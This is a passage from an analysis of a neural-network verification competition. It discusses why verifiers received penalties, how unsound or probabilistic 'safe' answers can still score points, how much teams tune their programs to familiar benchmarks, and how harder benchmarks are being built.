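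The second explanation seems more likely for most of them. A linear-programming solver usually returns a point on the boundary of the permitted region, where a rounding error can put the input outside it. For example, the closest single-precision number to 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.1, so it would fail an exact check against an upper limit of 0.1.

The distribution of the penalties fits this explanation. The limits in safeNLP come from numerical representations of sentences and are unlikely to be round numbers. The input limits in the logic puzzles and the two-level lattice networks are whole numbers, which computers store exactly, and nnenum found 39 violations in those two benchmarks without a penalty. NeuralSAT also got most of its penalties, 86 of 94, on safeNLP.

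This evidence is only circumstantial and does not rule out false proofs. In a clearer precedent, Agate's developer traced its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted counterexamples, so hundreds of penalties need not mean hundreds of false proofs. The public result files should show which answer nnenum gave in each case.

nnenum lost many points to penalties, but it would still have placed eleventh without them. It would have scored about 617 if it had answered "unknown" in all 58 cases, and about 633 if it had answered them all correctly.

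### Answers without proof

NNV had no penalties, but some of its "safe" answers may not be proofs. For some large networks it uses conformal verification, which guarantees only that most random inputs are safe. The rules have no separate category for probabilistic answers and award points for a "property proven", so a conformal result should not count. In practice, a "safe" answer ("unsat") earns 10 points unless another program finds a counterexample.

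Ladner and colleagues do not report which method produced each answer. NNV reported 93 properties safe on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet, two benchmarks whose image classifiers have millions of parameters. Many of these 173 answers may have come from the conformal method, because NNV's approximate star method proved none of the 30 OVAL21 instances in Tumlin and colleagues' tests. Without all 173, NNV's score would fall to about 1,046, just below CORA's.

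SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and answers "unsat" if none of them is unsafe. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but they earned points for 204 instances and led to at most two penalties.

The scoring system detects a false "safe" answer only if somebody finds a counterexample, and nobody found any on four of the regular benchmarks. One of these benchmarks tests vision transformers, which are image classifiers with attention layers. The α,β-CROWN team had removed the instances for which it found counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might not reveal unsound programs. ACT reported all 200 properties safe and α,β-CROWN reported 123, but the competition can't confirm whether ACT is right.

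The published results imply that a program that always answered "safe", without reading the network file, would have scored 100 on each of those four benchmarks and a combined 77 or so on two others with few violations. Its total of about 477 would have put it just behind nnenum. The score alone is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning, especially near the bottom of the table.

### Tuning for the benchmarks

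Another objection is that the ranking partly measures how well each team adjusts its program to familiar problems. NNV's developers say they choose its methods separately for each benchmark, and the competition reuses many benchmarks from year to year. A new user would not have settings chosen for their own network. NeuralSAT is an exception, since its developers say it needs no tuning.

The organisers have tried to limit this advantage. Brix, Bak and colleagues report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) that teams had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public. The organisers also ask benchmark designers to generate instances from a random seed, so that teams can't prepare for each one. But the networks often stay the same even when the test images change, and the 186 ACAS Xu instances do not change.

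Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to show what a user can do without special expertise. The program runs a standard attack and then computes bounds with existing software, without branch and bound. It settled 1,551 instances, or 46%, including 149 of the 150 in the malware benchmark. Benchmarks that such a simple program can nearly finish are of little use for comparing advanced verifiers.

Harder benchmarks are one response. ReluSplitter, from the NeuralSAT team, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. For example, if a neuron's input x is always between 1 and 3, its ReLU is stable and simply outputs x. The expression

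2 + max(0, x − 2) − max(0, 2 − x)

also equals x, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. On the benchmark made this way, which also includes some original networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, NNV 57 and n2v 33. Extra unstable neurons are especially costly for star sets.

Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include less tuning, stricter tests of soundness, and fixed benchmarks to measure progress from year to year.
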